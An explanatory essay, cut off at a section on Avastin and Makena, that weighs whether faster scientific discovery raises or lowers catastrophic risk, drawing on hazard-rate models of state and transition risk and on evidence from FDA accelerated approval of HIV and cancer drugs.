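# When speeding up discovery lowers catastrophic risk and when it raises it

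## What does speeding up discovery mean, and which risks are at stake?

Speeding up discovery means shortening the time between a scientific idea and its use, or increasing the number of ideas that are put to use. People disagree about whether this makes humanity safer. Faster research should bring vaccines and disease surveillance sooner, but it could also bring more dangers like nuclear weapons and engineered viruses before anyone has learned to manage them.

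Much of the argument is theoretical, but medicine is one of the few fields where governments have deliberately approved some products faster than others and recorded what happened. "Faster" can mean quite different things there, depending on which part of the process is sped up.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy, and sometimes back

A hypothetical cancer drug might start as a compound that blocks a protein a tumour needs. Chemists refine the compound and test it on animals to learn about doses and toxic effects. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a cost study for the US health department, estimate that this laboratory stage lasts 31.2 months on average across all types of drug. The developer then asks the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test the compound in people. The FDA has 30 days to answer and can stop a trial that would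 expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

FDA's *Step 3*, a page for patients, describes three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body tolerates, in 20 to 100 people. They are often healthy volunteers, but for a cancer drug they are patients with that cancer. Phase 2 has up to several hundred patients, too few to show whether the drug helps. Researchers try to settle that in phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 people. On Sertkaya and Berger's averages, the phases last 27.8, 34.0 and 38.0 months. The company then submits its results, and review takes another 16.2 months, including the time the company spends answering the FDA's questions. End to end, all the stages of development take 147 months, a little over twelve years.

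Only 8.5% of drug candidates that enter the laboratory stage reach the market, and only 4.1% of cancer drug candidates do. Estimates of the share of phase 3 drugs that succeed conflict. Sertkaya and Berger estimate 65.5%, while the FDA page gives 25–30% without citing a source. By either estimate, the great majority of candidates fail before a regulator receives an application to sell them.

A drug can have serious harms that are discovered only after approval. Multiplying Sertkaya and Berger's averages for trials per application and patients per trial gives roughly 2,100 people studied before approval. If the cancer drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 2,100 people is about 19%, and actually lower because some of them took a placebo or another treatment. If a million patients then take the drug, there will be about a hundred cases. The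 US National Academies, which advise the government on science, call the discovery of new harms after approval "part of the normal, natural history of approved drugs".

Regulators look for those cases in reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. They also search insurance claims and electronic health records, as the FDA explains in *Step 5*. They first find a safety signal, which is evidence, usually from use after approval, that a product may cause a harm not seen in its trials. A signal is not proof, because the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused the harm, as the European Medicines Agency points out in *Signal management*. The agency's safety committee may decide to do nothing for now, ask for a new study, change the printed warnings or urgently restrict the drug. The strongest step is withdrawal, which removes a product or one of its approved uses from the market.

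### Four ways to go faster

The mildest way to save time is to overlap the same steps, as drug companies already do. Phase 1 lasts 27.8 months on average, but Sertkaya and Berger estimate that companies start phase 2 after only 16.6 months, once the first results on safety and dosing are in. Applying their overlap ratios to all three phases shortens the whole path from 147 months to about 117. The trials include no fewer patients, and the regulator still gets the same evidence. The main drawback is financial, since a company may pay for a phase 2 trial of a drug that phase 1 then rules out. Some patients also take the drug before the early safety results are complete.

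A second way is to review the same evidence sooner. Under priority review, described in FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), the agency aims to decide in 6 months instead of 10 on a drug that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. A pilot announced in June 2025 aimed for one to two months for products that matched national priorities, without changing the standards for approval. Under the pilot, 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 have won approval, several of them at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the pilot, but the health department denies this.

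Review takes up 16 of the 147 months, so even an instant decision would shorten the path by only 11%. The obvious worry is that hurried reviewers will overlook something already in the file.

Deciding on weaker evidence is a different matter. To prove that the imaginary cancer drug lengthens lives, researchers may have to follow patients for years, but they can see quickly whether tumours shrink. Tumour shrinkage can then serve as a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that researchers expect to predict whether patients live longer or better. Some surrogates are educated guesses, but others are well tested. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of LDL cholesterol, which predicts heart disease reliably enough that the FDA accepts it for ordinary approval.

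Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The law also allows approval based on a clinical measure that can be assessed earlier than survival or irreversible harm. The FDA created this route in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis and had used it 278 times by the end of 2021. In exchange, the company must run a later confirmatory trial to show whether the drug helps patients. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that this trial be under way before it approves the drug, and companies must report on progress about every 180 days.

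The agency can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual if the company delays the trial, if the trial fails to confirm a benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes it misleadingly. In its draft guidance, FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), the agency acknowledges that patients may run the risks of a drug that turns out not to help them, and that smaller or shorter trials reveal less about rare or delayed harms.

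Emergency use authorisation lowers the standard further, but it applies only once the government has declared an emergency. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (Food and Drug Law Institute, 2021) lists the remaining tests: it must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Ordinary approval is stricter, because the FDA must conclude that the product is safe and effective. The authorisation lapses when the emergency declaration ends, and the FDA can revoke it earlier.

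These routes can overlap. A drug can have both accelerated approval and priority review, in which case the agency reviews weaker evidence in less time. If such a drug proves harmful or ineffective, it takes some care to work out whether the weaker evidence or the faster review was responsible.

Last, discovery can become cheaper, so that more people can do it. This would matter a great deal to medicine. The laboratory stage accounts for only 7% of what a company spends directly on a successful drug, but 40% of the expected cost once Sertkaya and Berger include failures and the years that money is tied up. A tool that found good compounds cheaply would reduce the costs that make up that 40%.

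Speeding up discovery with AI would also change who can do frontier research. The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, argues that technology has done more good than harm so far partly because invention takes large teams of specialists. People who want to cure a disease can recruit a team openly, while people who want to cause one have to recruit in secret, which is much harder. Clancy worries that AI could weaken this protection by putting frontier science within reach of small groups, or even of one disturbed person with moderate wealth and a language model. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because drug developers who use parallel trials, quick reviews and early approvals still have to apply to a regulator, and someone building a weapon would not.

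### The risks at stake

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or does comparable damage. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

Researchers compare the danger in a fast world and a slow one using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives a total, H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). Clancy relays an example from the economist Charles Jones in which AI makes everyone richer but has a 1% chance each year of killing us all. After 40 years, H is 0.4 and the probability of catastrophe is about 33%.

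Suppose a protective technology would halve the yearly rate to 0.5%. If it arrives after 20 years, H falls to 0.3 and the 40-year probability to 26%. If faster science delivers it after 10 years, H is 0.25 and the probability is 22%, four percentage points lower. But suppose the same acceleration also brings new dangers that double the rate to 2% during those first 10 years. H is then 0.35 and the probability is 30%, higher than in the slow case. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any precision, but they show that faster science can raise the total risk even when it brings protection sooner. The calculation also treats all danger as building up year by year, although some of it comes from the act of developing a new technology, however long that takes.

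### The claims, and why medicine can test them

The case for faster science as a safety measure comes down to four claims:

- Speed brings protection sooner.
- Delay costs more lives than haste does.
- When haste leads to mistakes, people catch them and correct them.
- Faster science therefore lowers catastrophic risk.

Someone can accept everything before the "therefore" and still reject the conclusion, either because they think the worst mistakes can't be corrected or because they think easier discovery helps attackers more than defenders.

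Medicine is a good place to test the claims because its decisions and their effects are well recorded. Approvals have known dates, so researchers can estimate how many patients received a treatment who would otherwise have waited, and how many life-years they gained. A life-year is one additional year lived by one person because of a treatment. Researchers can count the patients through trial registers, insurance claims and death records. Regulators also publish new warnings and withdrawals, so researchers can look up how long after a drug's release its harm was discovered. Few other fields have such records. There is no comparable register of laboratory accidents that nearly started a pandemic, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a delayed discovery would have prevented.

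The medical record has two gaps that matter for the last claim. It contains plenty of evidence about quick reviews and early approvals, but far less about what happens when discovery becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. It also concerns products whose harm is mostly limited to the people who take them. If the imaginary cancer drug damages livers, doctors can stop prescribing it, and the number of new victims soon falls towards zero. High-hazard research is research in which one accident or misuse could cause a catastrophe. For example, a virus that escapes from a laboratory goes on infecting people after the laboratory has closed.

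## Why would faster discovery lower the risk of catastrophe?

Faster research can shorten the time between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose that on present trends somebody will invent a dangerous tool in year 10, such as a cheap way to build viruses, and that a countermeasure will follow in year 16. In the six years between, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses the tool to cause a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all six years is 0.99^6, or 94.1%, so the risk is 5.9%. (The formula 1 − e^(−H) gives 5.8%, because it spreads the danger continuously over each year.)

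What happens when research doubles in speed depends on which research it is:

| Research that doubles in speed | Tool arrives | Countermeasure arrives | Years of danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Both | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Only the tool | Year 5 | Year 16 | 11 | 10.5% |
| Only the countermeasure | Year 10 | Year 8 | 0 | 0% |

The risk can stay the same even if protection speeds up somewhat less than danger. If the dangerous tool arrives in year 5, a countermeasure in year 11 still leaves a six-year gap, and protective research that is 45% faster would meet that date.

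### Less time at each level of technology

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, make a general version of the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The paper is about existential catastrophes, but its reasoning about time spent in danger also applies to smaller ones.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level comes with dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases and making vaccines. This is a model of state risk, the danger that builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year they exist is another chance for a nuclear war to start.

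To add up the danger, take one short stretch of progress, from A to A + dA. If technology advances at a speed of Ȧ levels per year, the world takes dA/Ȧ years to cross that stretch. The danger on the way is the hazard rate multiplied by the number of years, or δ(A) × dA/Ȧ. Adding up all the stretches from today's level, A₀, gives the cumulative risk:

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, from A₀ to ∞

The speed Ȧ appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any stretch reduces the danger from that stretch and leaves the others unchanged. The total, H, therefore cannot rise. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain unless a lasting acceleration makes H finite. If H is finite, humanity's chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−H), and moving faster increases that chance.

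Faster progress can still make the near term more dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 20 years, then 0.5% a year for 20 years, then zero. The cumulative hazard H is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 11.3%. At double speed, the world finishes both stages in 20 years, so H is 0.06 and the probability is 5.8%. But over the first 20 years, the risk is 5.8% in the fast world and only 2.0% in the slow one. In year 15, people in the fast world would face five times the yearly danger of people in the slow world, and might reasonably conclude that acceleration had been a mistake. In slides on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept the odd implication that concern for the short term, rather than the long term, can justify slowing down.

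Stopping discovery altogether is the worst choice in this model. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year for ever, a catastrophe would eventually come, after 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again.

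A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that this probably breaks down if the worst danger is still ahead and is great enough. It does break down if the world can stop. Suppose the hazard rate today is 0.01% a year, and the technologies ahead carry a total H of 3, which means a 95% chance of catastrophe. A world that stopped short of them would take 30,000 years to build up the same risk. Someone who cares enormously about the distant future might still continue for the 5% chance of reaching safety, but most people would surely rather stop. Slowing down without stopping doesn't help, because the world would reach the same technologies later and then spend longer among them.

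### Safety measures that do not speed up

All of this assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, including laws, inspections and treaties. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which they multiply the level of technology by a factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. This factor represents safety policies and tools that improve at their own pace, however fast the rest of technology moves.

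Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + t, total H never exceeds 0.02 and the risk that a catastrophe ever happens is 2%. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the risk over the first hundred years is 16.6%, compared with 1.8% in the slow case. Over 10,000 years it is 86%, and eventually a catastrophe is certain. The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, but in the fast case it falls too slowly for total H to stay finite.

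This limitation is serious because many safeguards take a fixed amount of time. Better software for chemists does not help a legislature pass laws faster, and a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. If the countermeasure in the opening example were a system of laboratory inspections that governments could not have ready before year 16, speeding up science would speed up only the tool, and the risk would be 10.5%.

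### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that safety policy may respond to technology, because technology makes people richer. A poor family may accept a dangerous job because the extra income helps it a great deal, while a rich family gains much less from the same money and has a more comfortable life to lose. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is above 1, it falls fast enough that people become willing to give up a growing share of their consumption for safety as they get richer.

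In the fuller model, a planner decides each year what fraction, x, of potential consumption to allow. The rest is given up for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. Since α is above zero, new technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. But since β is larger than α, society can make the world safer by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

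At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, sacrifices become worthwhile and the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate in macroeconomics.

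Faster discovery then lowers the risk of catastrophe because society becomes richer and more careful sooner, and because the prospect of a better future gives people a reason to take more care now.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year by 2024, peaks around 2049 at a little under 0.2%, and then declines slowly. Humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%.

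If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the world would skip the danger of those years, during which the hazard rate would have grown by 2% a year from 0.1%. This would reduce H by 0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt from 0 to 10, which is 0.011. The chance of survival would rise by 1.1% in relative terms, from 65% to 65.7%. Doubling the speed of progress for a decade would have a similar effect, adding 0.8 percentage points.

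The gain is small because most of the danger comes much later. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to an H of 0.43, and the 25 years before the peak account for only 0.03 of that. The rest builds up over centuries because the hazard rate eventually declines by only about 0.4% a year. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would at least halve H, raising the chance of survival to about 81% or more. If the model is right, the case for a lasting acceleration is therefore much stronger than the case for a single leap. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to illustrate the model clearly, so the percentages are not forecasts.

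### Will anyone buy the safety?

With the simulation's inputs, society would be giving up more than half of its potential consumption to reduce risk within 60 years of the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even so, the increase in the simulation is hard to imagine.

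The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, which he wrote alone, consumption caused the danger, but Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from technology itself. The 2024 model partly answers this by letting technology raise the hazard rate directly. It still assumes that β is larger than α, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner have measured neither. If technology creates danger faster than sacrifices can remove it, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero.

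Rivalry is the objection I​ would weigh most heavily among those that concern policy.

A participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that governments may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich their citizens are. Companies can face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk that it ends in disaster.

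People also underpay for safety for ordinary reasons. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh lists several in a Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A country that prevents a pandemic pays the whole cost, while every other country shares the benefit. Future generations would benefit most, but they cannot vote or pay. A government that prevents a disaster also has no visible result to show for the money it spent.

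Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed. They also warn that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit in their model comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* uses the model to support the view that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". That goes too far, because the model's result for policy depends on people spending heavily on safety.

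### When the research itself is dangerous

Transition risk is the danger that comes from developing a new technology. A virology experiment might release a virus, or a new AI system might cause harm as soon as its developers switch it on. Once the world has survived such a step, the danger from it is over. Spending less time at each level of technology does not reduce this risk, because reaching the next level still requires the same steps.

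Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Leaving policy aside, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total danger changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). The table uses an H of 0.06, which means a risk of 5.8% at the original speed.

| ζ | Yearly danger at double speed | H at double speed | Risk at double speed |
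|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.042 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 0.060 | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 0.085 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 0.120 | 11.3% |

Speed lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. When ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous whether laboratories run it alone or alongside others. A hundred experiments with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster carry a combined risk of about 1%, whether they take one year or ten. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous if they happen together, which could be because hurried staff make more mistakes or because laboratories start their next experiments before they have learned from the last ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ, and it could easily differ between virology and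 AI.

The case where ζ is 1 corresponds to a model by Charles Jones. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compares research to Russian roulette. At each turn, a society chooses whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a fatal disaster. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as

g > π/(1 − π) × V

where V is the value people place on one period of life, divided by what they consume in that period.

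If g is 2% and π is one in 1,000, society should stop once V reaches about 20. V rises as people get richer if γ is at least 1. If γ is 2 and V starts at 5, V reaches 20 when consumption has grown 3.5 times, which takes 63 turns. The chance of a disaster during those turns is 6.1%. Taking the turns twice as fast doesn't change that chance, because there are still 63 of them, and only stopping after fewer turns would lower it.

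Jones's roulette model has no state risk, so stopping is safe in it. The real world already has nuclear weapons, so it has state risk as well as transition risk. Suppose that, at today's speed, state risk adds 0.04 to H and transition risk adds 0.01, with a ζ of 2. At m times today's speed, H is 0.04/m + 0.01m. Doubling the speed reduces H from 0.05 to its minimum of 0.04. At four times today's speed, H is back to 0.05, and at either eight times or half today's speed, it is 0.085.

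Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, put more emphasis on this trade-off and conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, they explain that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a more modest claim than "faster is safer", and it leaves open whether the world is now above or below the safest speed.

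Policy could make faster discovery safer even when ζ is above 1, because people may take more precautions when they see more danger. In the 2024 model, once society starts making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's inputs, that limit is 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula is generous, because it assumes that one precaution covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works this way, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. In the simulation, those sacrifices also don't begin until around 2049, and the limit is 1 before then.

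### Choosing what to speed up

Jones then builds a more detailed model in which scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, it becomes best to move scientists towards saving lives. Consumption then grows more slowly than it could, perhaps by 1% a year instead of 4%, but research never has to stop.

Differential technology development applies a similar idea to catastrophes by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version, which calls for delaying dangerous technologies as well as hastening beneficial ones. In the opening example, delaying the tool by two years or hastening the countermeasure by two years would each shorten the gap to four years and lower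 the risk to 3.9%, but delaying the tool would also postpone any good uses of it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their general result is most useful where nobody can separate protective research from dangerous research.

In biology, the same research may often speed up both a threat and the defence against it. Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture that better models can help people design both vaccines and pathogens. He describes how researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, by ordering fragments of DNA and assembling them, which cost about $100,000 and took roughly six months. Faster DNA synthesis also helps medical research, so a funder who paid for it would bring forward both the dangerous tool and the countermeasure,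 without knowing which would be sped up more. The market is unlikely to solve this problem. Leigh argues that companies can profit from powerful new capabilities, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and future generations.

Scientists also sometimes can't build a defence until they know what the danger looks like. Suppose they can start work on the countermeasure only once the tool exists, and they need six years. Doubling the speed of protective research then leaves a three-year gap and a 3.0% risk, whereas in the original example it removed the risk completely. General defences are therefore more promising. Wastewater monitoring that can detect any unfamiliar pathogen, and vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus, could be ready in year 8 even if nobody knew what was coming in year 10.

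## What did approving drugs on early evidence gain and lose?

The FDA began to approve drugs on early evidence because of AIDS. Until 1991, AZT was the only drug doctors had that attacked HIV itself, and people with AIDS campaigned to try new drugs before the usual trials had finished. In October 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, based on a surrogate endpoint. This was the patients' count of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that HIV destroys. The AIDS activist organisation Treatment Action Group recalls that CD4 counts rose slightly on ddI but kept falling on AZT.

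Nobody yet knew whether having a few more cells would help patients survive. Results on illness and death arrived in 1992, and after reviewing them the FDA's advisers voted 7–2 in favour of the drug, the trade newspaper BioWorld reported. That December the agency made this way of approving drugs a formal route called accelerated approval.

Some activists later had doubts. About 16,000 people took ddI outside the trials through an early-access scheme that began in 1989. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* argues that a much larger trial would have made the scheme unnecessary and given an answer in six months instead of three years. The group's *FDA Regulation of Anti-HIV Drugs* adds that companies, unsure what the FDA required, began applying with weaker evidence. The agency approved two more drugs, ddC and d4T, despite conflicting data.

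### What the HIV drugs gained

The big improvement came with the next group of drugs. Between November 1995 and March 1996, the FDA approved Epivir and three protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce. *Estimating the Impact of Medical Innovation* (Duggan and Evans, 2008) followed HIV and AIDS patients in California's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Before the approvals, about 7% of these patients died each quarter. A year and a half later, almost 60% were taking at least one of the new drugs, and the quarterly death rate had fallen to 2%.

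Approval dates mattered a great deal because the first Epivir prescription in the California data came only ten days after the FDA's decision. At a death rate of 7% a quarter, 25 of every 100 patients die within a year, compared with about 8 at a rate of 2%. A year's delay would therefore have meant roughly 17 more deaths that year for every 100 patients.

NIH's *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life* (2006) reports a simulation of the Americans who entered care for AIDS from 1989 to 2003, with and without the treatments of the time. Treatment added an estimated 2.8 million life-years, 2.3 million of them for patients who entered care from 1996 onwards.

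But this is the value of the treatments, not of approving them early. If the FDA had waited for longer trials, many of these patients would still have received the drugs, only later. In *A Re-examination of the Costs of Medical R&D*, Philipson, Sun and colleagues estimate the value of speed alone. They calculate how much patients would have paid for longer lives and subtract the cost of the drugs. By this measure, combination therapy was worth $364 billion to patients, and having it one year sooner would have added $19 billion. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, helped pay for the study. Even on the study's figures, getting the drugs a year sooner was worth only about a twentieth as much as having them at all.

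Quick review, as well as the use of surrogates, sped up the approval of the three protease inhibitors. The FDA page *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval* lists their review times as three months, two and a half months and six weeks.

### The move to cancer

Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of accelerated approvals in the first ten years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. From 2012 to 2021, cancer accounted for 83%. The usual cancer surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, which is the time a patient lives before the cancer grows or spreads. Neither predicts very reliably how long patients will live.

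*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. (The FDA approves a drug separately for each use, such as a particular cancer at a particular stage.) By August 2024, the agency had converted 102 of them to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were awaiting a decision. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

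The original evidence was often limited. For the 102 uses that later won full approval, the typical trial had 143 patients. More than two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group, so researchers could see that tumours shrank but not whether patients did better than they would have on another treatment.

The wait for full approval depended heavily on when the confirmatory trial began. If the trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, full approval took a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years if it was not. Starting early saves time, but companies may also start sooner when they expect the trial to succeed. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that went on to lengthen lives reached full approval in 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. They suggest that patients and doctors treat a long delay as a warning sign.

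### Did the drugs help patients?

Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). The other seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to full approval.

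They also examined the basis for 48 conversions of drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. Only 19 were based on longer survival. Most of the others were again based on a surrogate, usually progression-free survival, and in one case the FDA converted a drug whose confirmatory trial had failed. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), Cliff pointed out that the FDA loses much of its leverage after conversion, because it becomes harder to make a company finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

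Patterson and colleagues (2024) object to these findings in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, written for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund. They argue that a drug can fail to beat the existing treatment and still work equally well. Companies also often run confirmatory trials in patients who are less ill than those who first received the drug, and a survival gain is harder to detect in people who would live for years anyway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect on survival.

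For these reasons, some of the 19 drugs may be better than they look. But a company that sells a drug on the promise of a benefit should eventually be able to show it, and patients can't tell whether a drug has no benefit or one that hasn't been detected.

Accelerated approval looks better when compared with cancer drug approvals in general. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covers 392 US approvals of cancer uses from 2006 to 2023 and finds a survival benefit for 32%. A separate count of 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 found a benefit for 30%. Accelerated approvals therefore seem about as likely to lengthen life as cancer drug approvals overall, though the two samples overlap. Much of the problem is that the FDA readily accepts surrogates for cancer drugs on any route.

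### How many life-years did patients gain?

A simple way to value speed in drug development is to multiply the number of patients who need a drug each year by the extra life it gives each of them and by how many years sooner it arrives. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* does this for the lung cancer drug erlotinib. Erlotinib adds 0.17 years of life for a typical patient, and 152,794 North Americans a year could take it, so making it available a year sooner would gain about 26,000 life-years. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every eligible patient gets the drug.

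Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, used insurance records instead of this assumption. They studied the 90 uses counted above in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. For each use, they estimated how many patients began treatment between accelerated approval and either full approval or withdrawal, up to the end of 2020. Without accelerated approval, these patients would have had to wait. They then used survival results from clinical trials to simulate how long these patients survived, following them to the end of 2022.

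About 178,708 patients got early access, and together they gained 76,164 life-years. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab for lung cancer. Of the 90 uses, 41 gave no extra life, and four seem to have shortened lives. About 17% of patients received a drug for a use that later came off the market. That share had risen to 26% by 2020, the last year of the count.

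In breast cancer, for example, early access gave 31,245 patients a total of 1,648 more life-years, or only about 19 days each. Three of the six breast cancer uses lengthened lives, but the FDA confirmed those after an average of only 16 months. The uses with no survival benefit remained unresolved for 36 months, so they had more than twice as long to attract patients.

Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* describes a study that the company paid for, with a much larger total of 263,000 life-years. Patterson and colleagues use this figure to argue that the route works as intended. The gap between the two estimates looks like a dispute about how good the drugs are, but the average gain per patient suggests otherwise:

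| | Naci and colleagues | Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 178,708, all on Medicare | About 911,000 across the US |
| Drugs | 90 uses approved in 2012–2020 | 69 treatments approved in 2006–2022 |
| Life-years gained | 76,164 | 263,000 (148,000 to 368,000 under other assumptions) |
| Average gain per patient | 5.1 months | 3.5 months |

The industry's total is larger because it includes five times as many patients over a longer period. If younger patients gained as much per person as Medicare patients, including them would at most roughly double the Medicare total, to about 150,000, because Medicare patients receive more than half of US cancer diagnoses. That is at the bottom of the industry's range before adding the extra years of approvals.

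Naci and colleagues also object that the industry study left out 47% of eligible approvals, took patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and included survival results from non-randomized studies. If the missing drugs did nothing for survival, leaving them out does not change the total, but it means the study doesn't count the patients who took them and gained nothing.

For some cancers, the estimates differ much more. The conference abstract *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* credits early access with nearly 160,000 life-years among 233,305 breast cancer patients. That is eight months each, or 13 times the Medicare estimate, a difference that patient numbers can't explain. The choice of drugs, the assumed length of early access and the survival gain credited to each drug must matter a lot. I therefore trust the finding that early access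 saved tens of thousands of life-years or more, but not any exact total.

Both totals also leave out drugs that exist only because surrogates make trials shorter. The economist Budish and colleagues find that private companies neglect research that takes a long time to pay off, and discuss surrogate endpoints as one remedy. If a company would never have developed a drug without a quick route to market, then all of the drug's benefit counts as a gain from early approval, not just the benefit from the first few years.

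### Avastin and Makena

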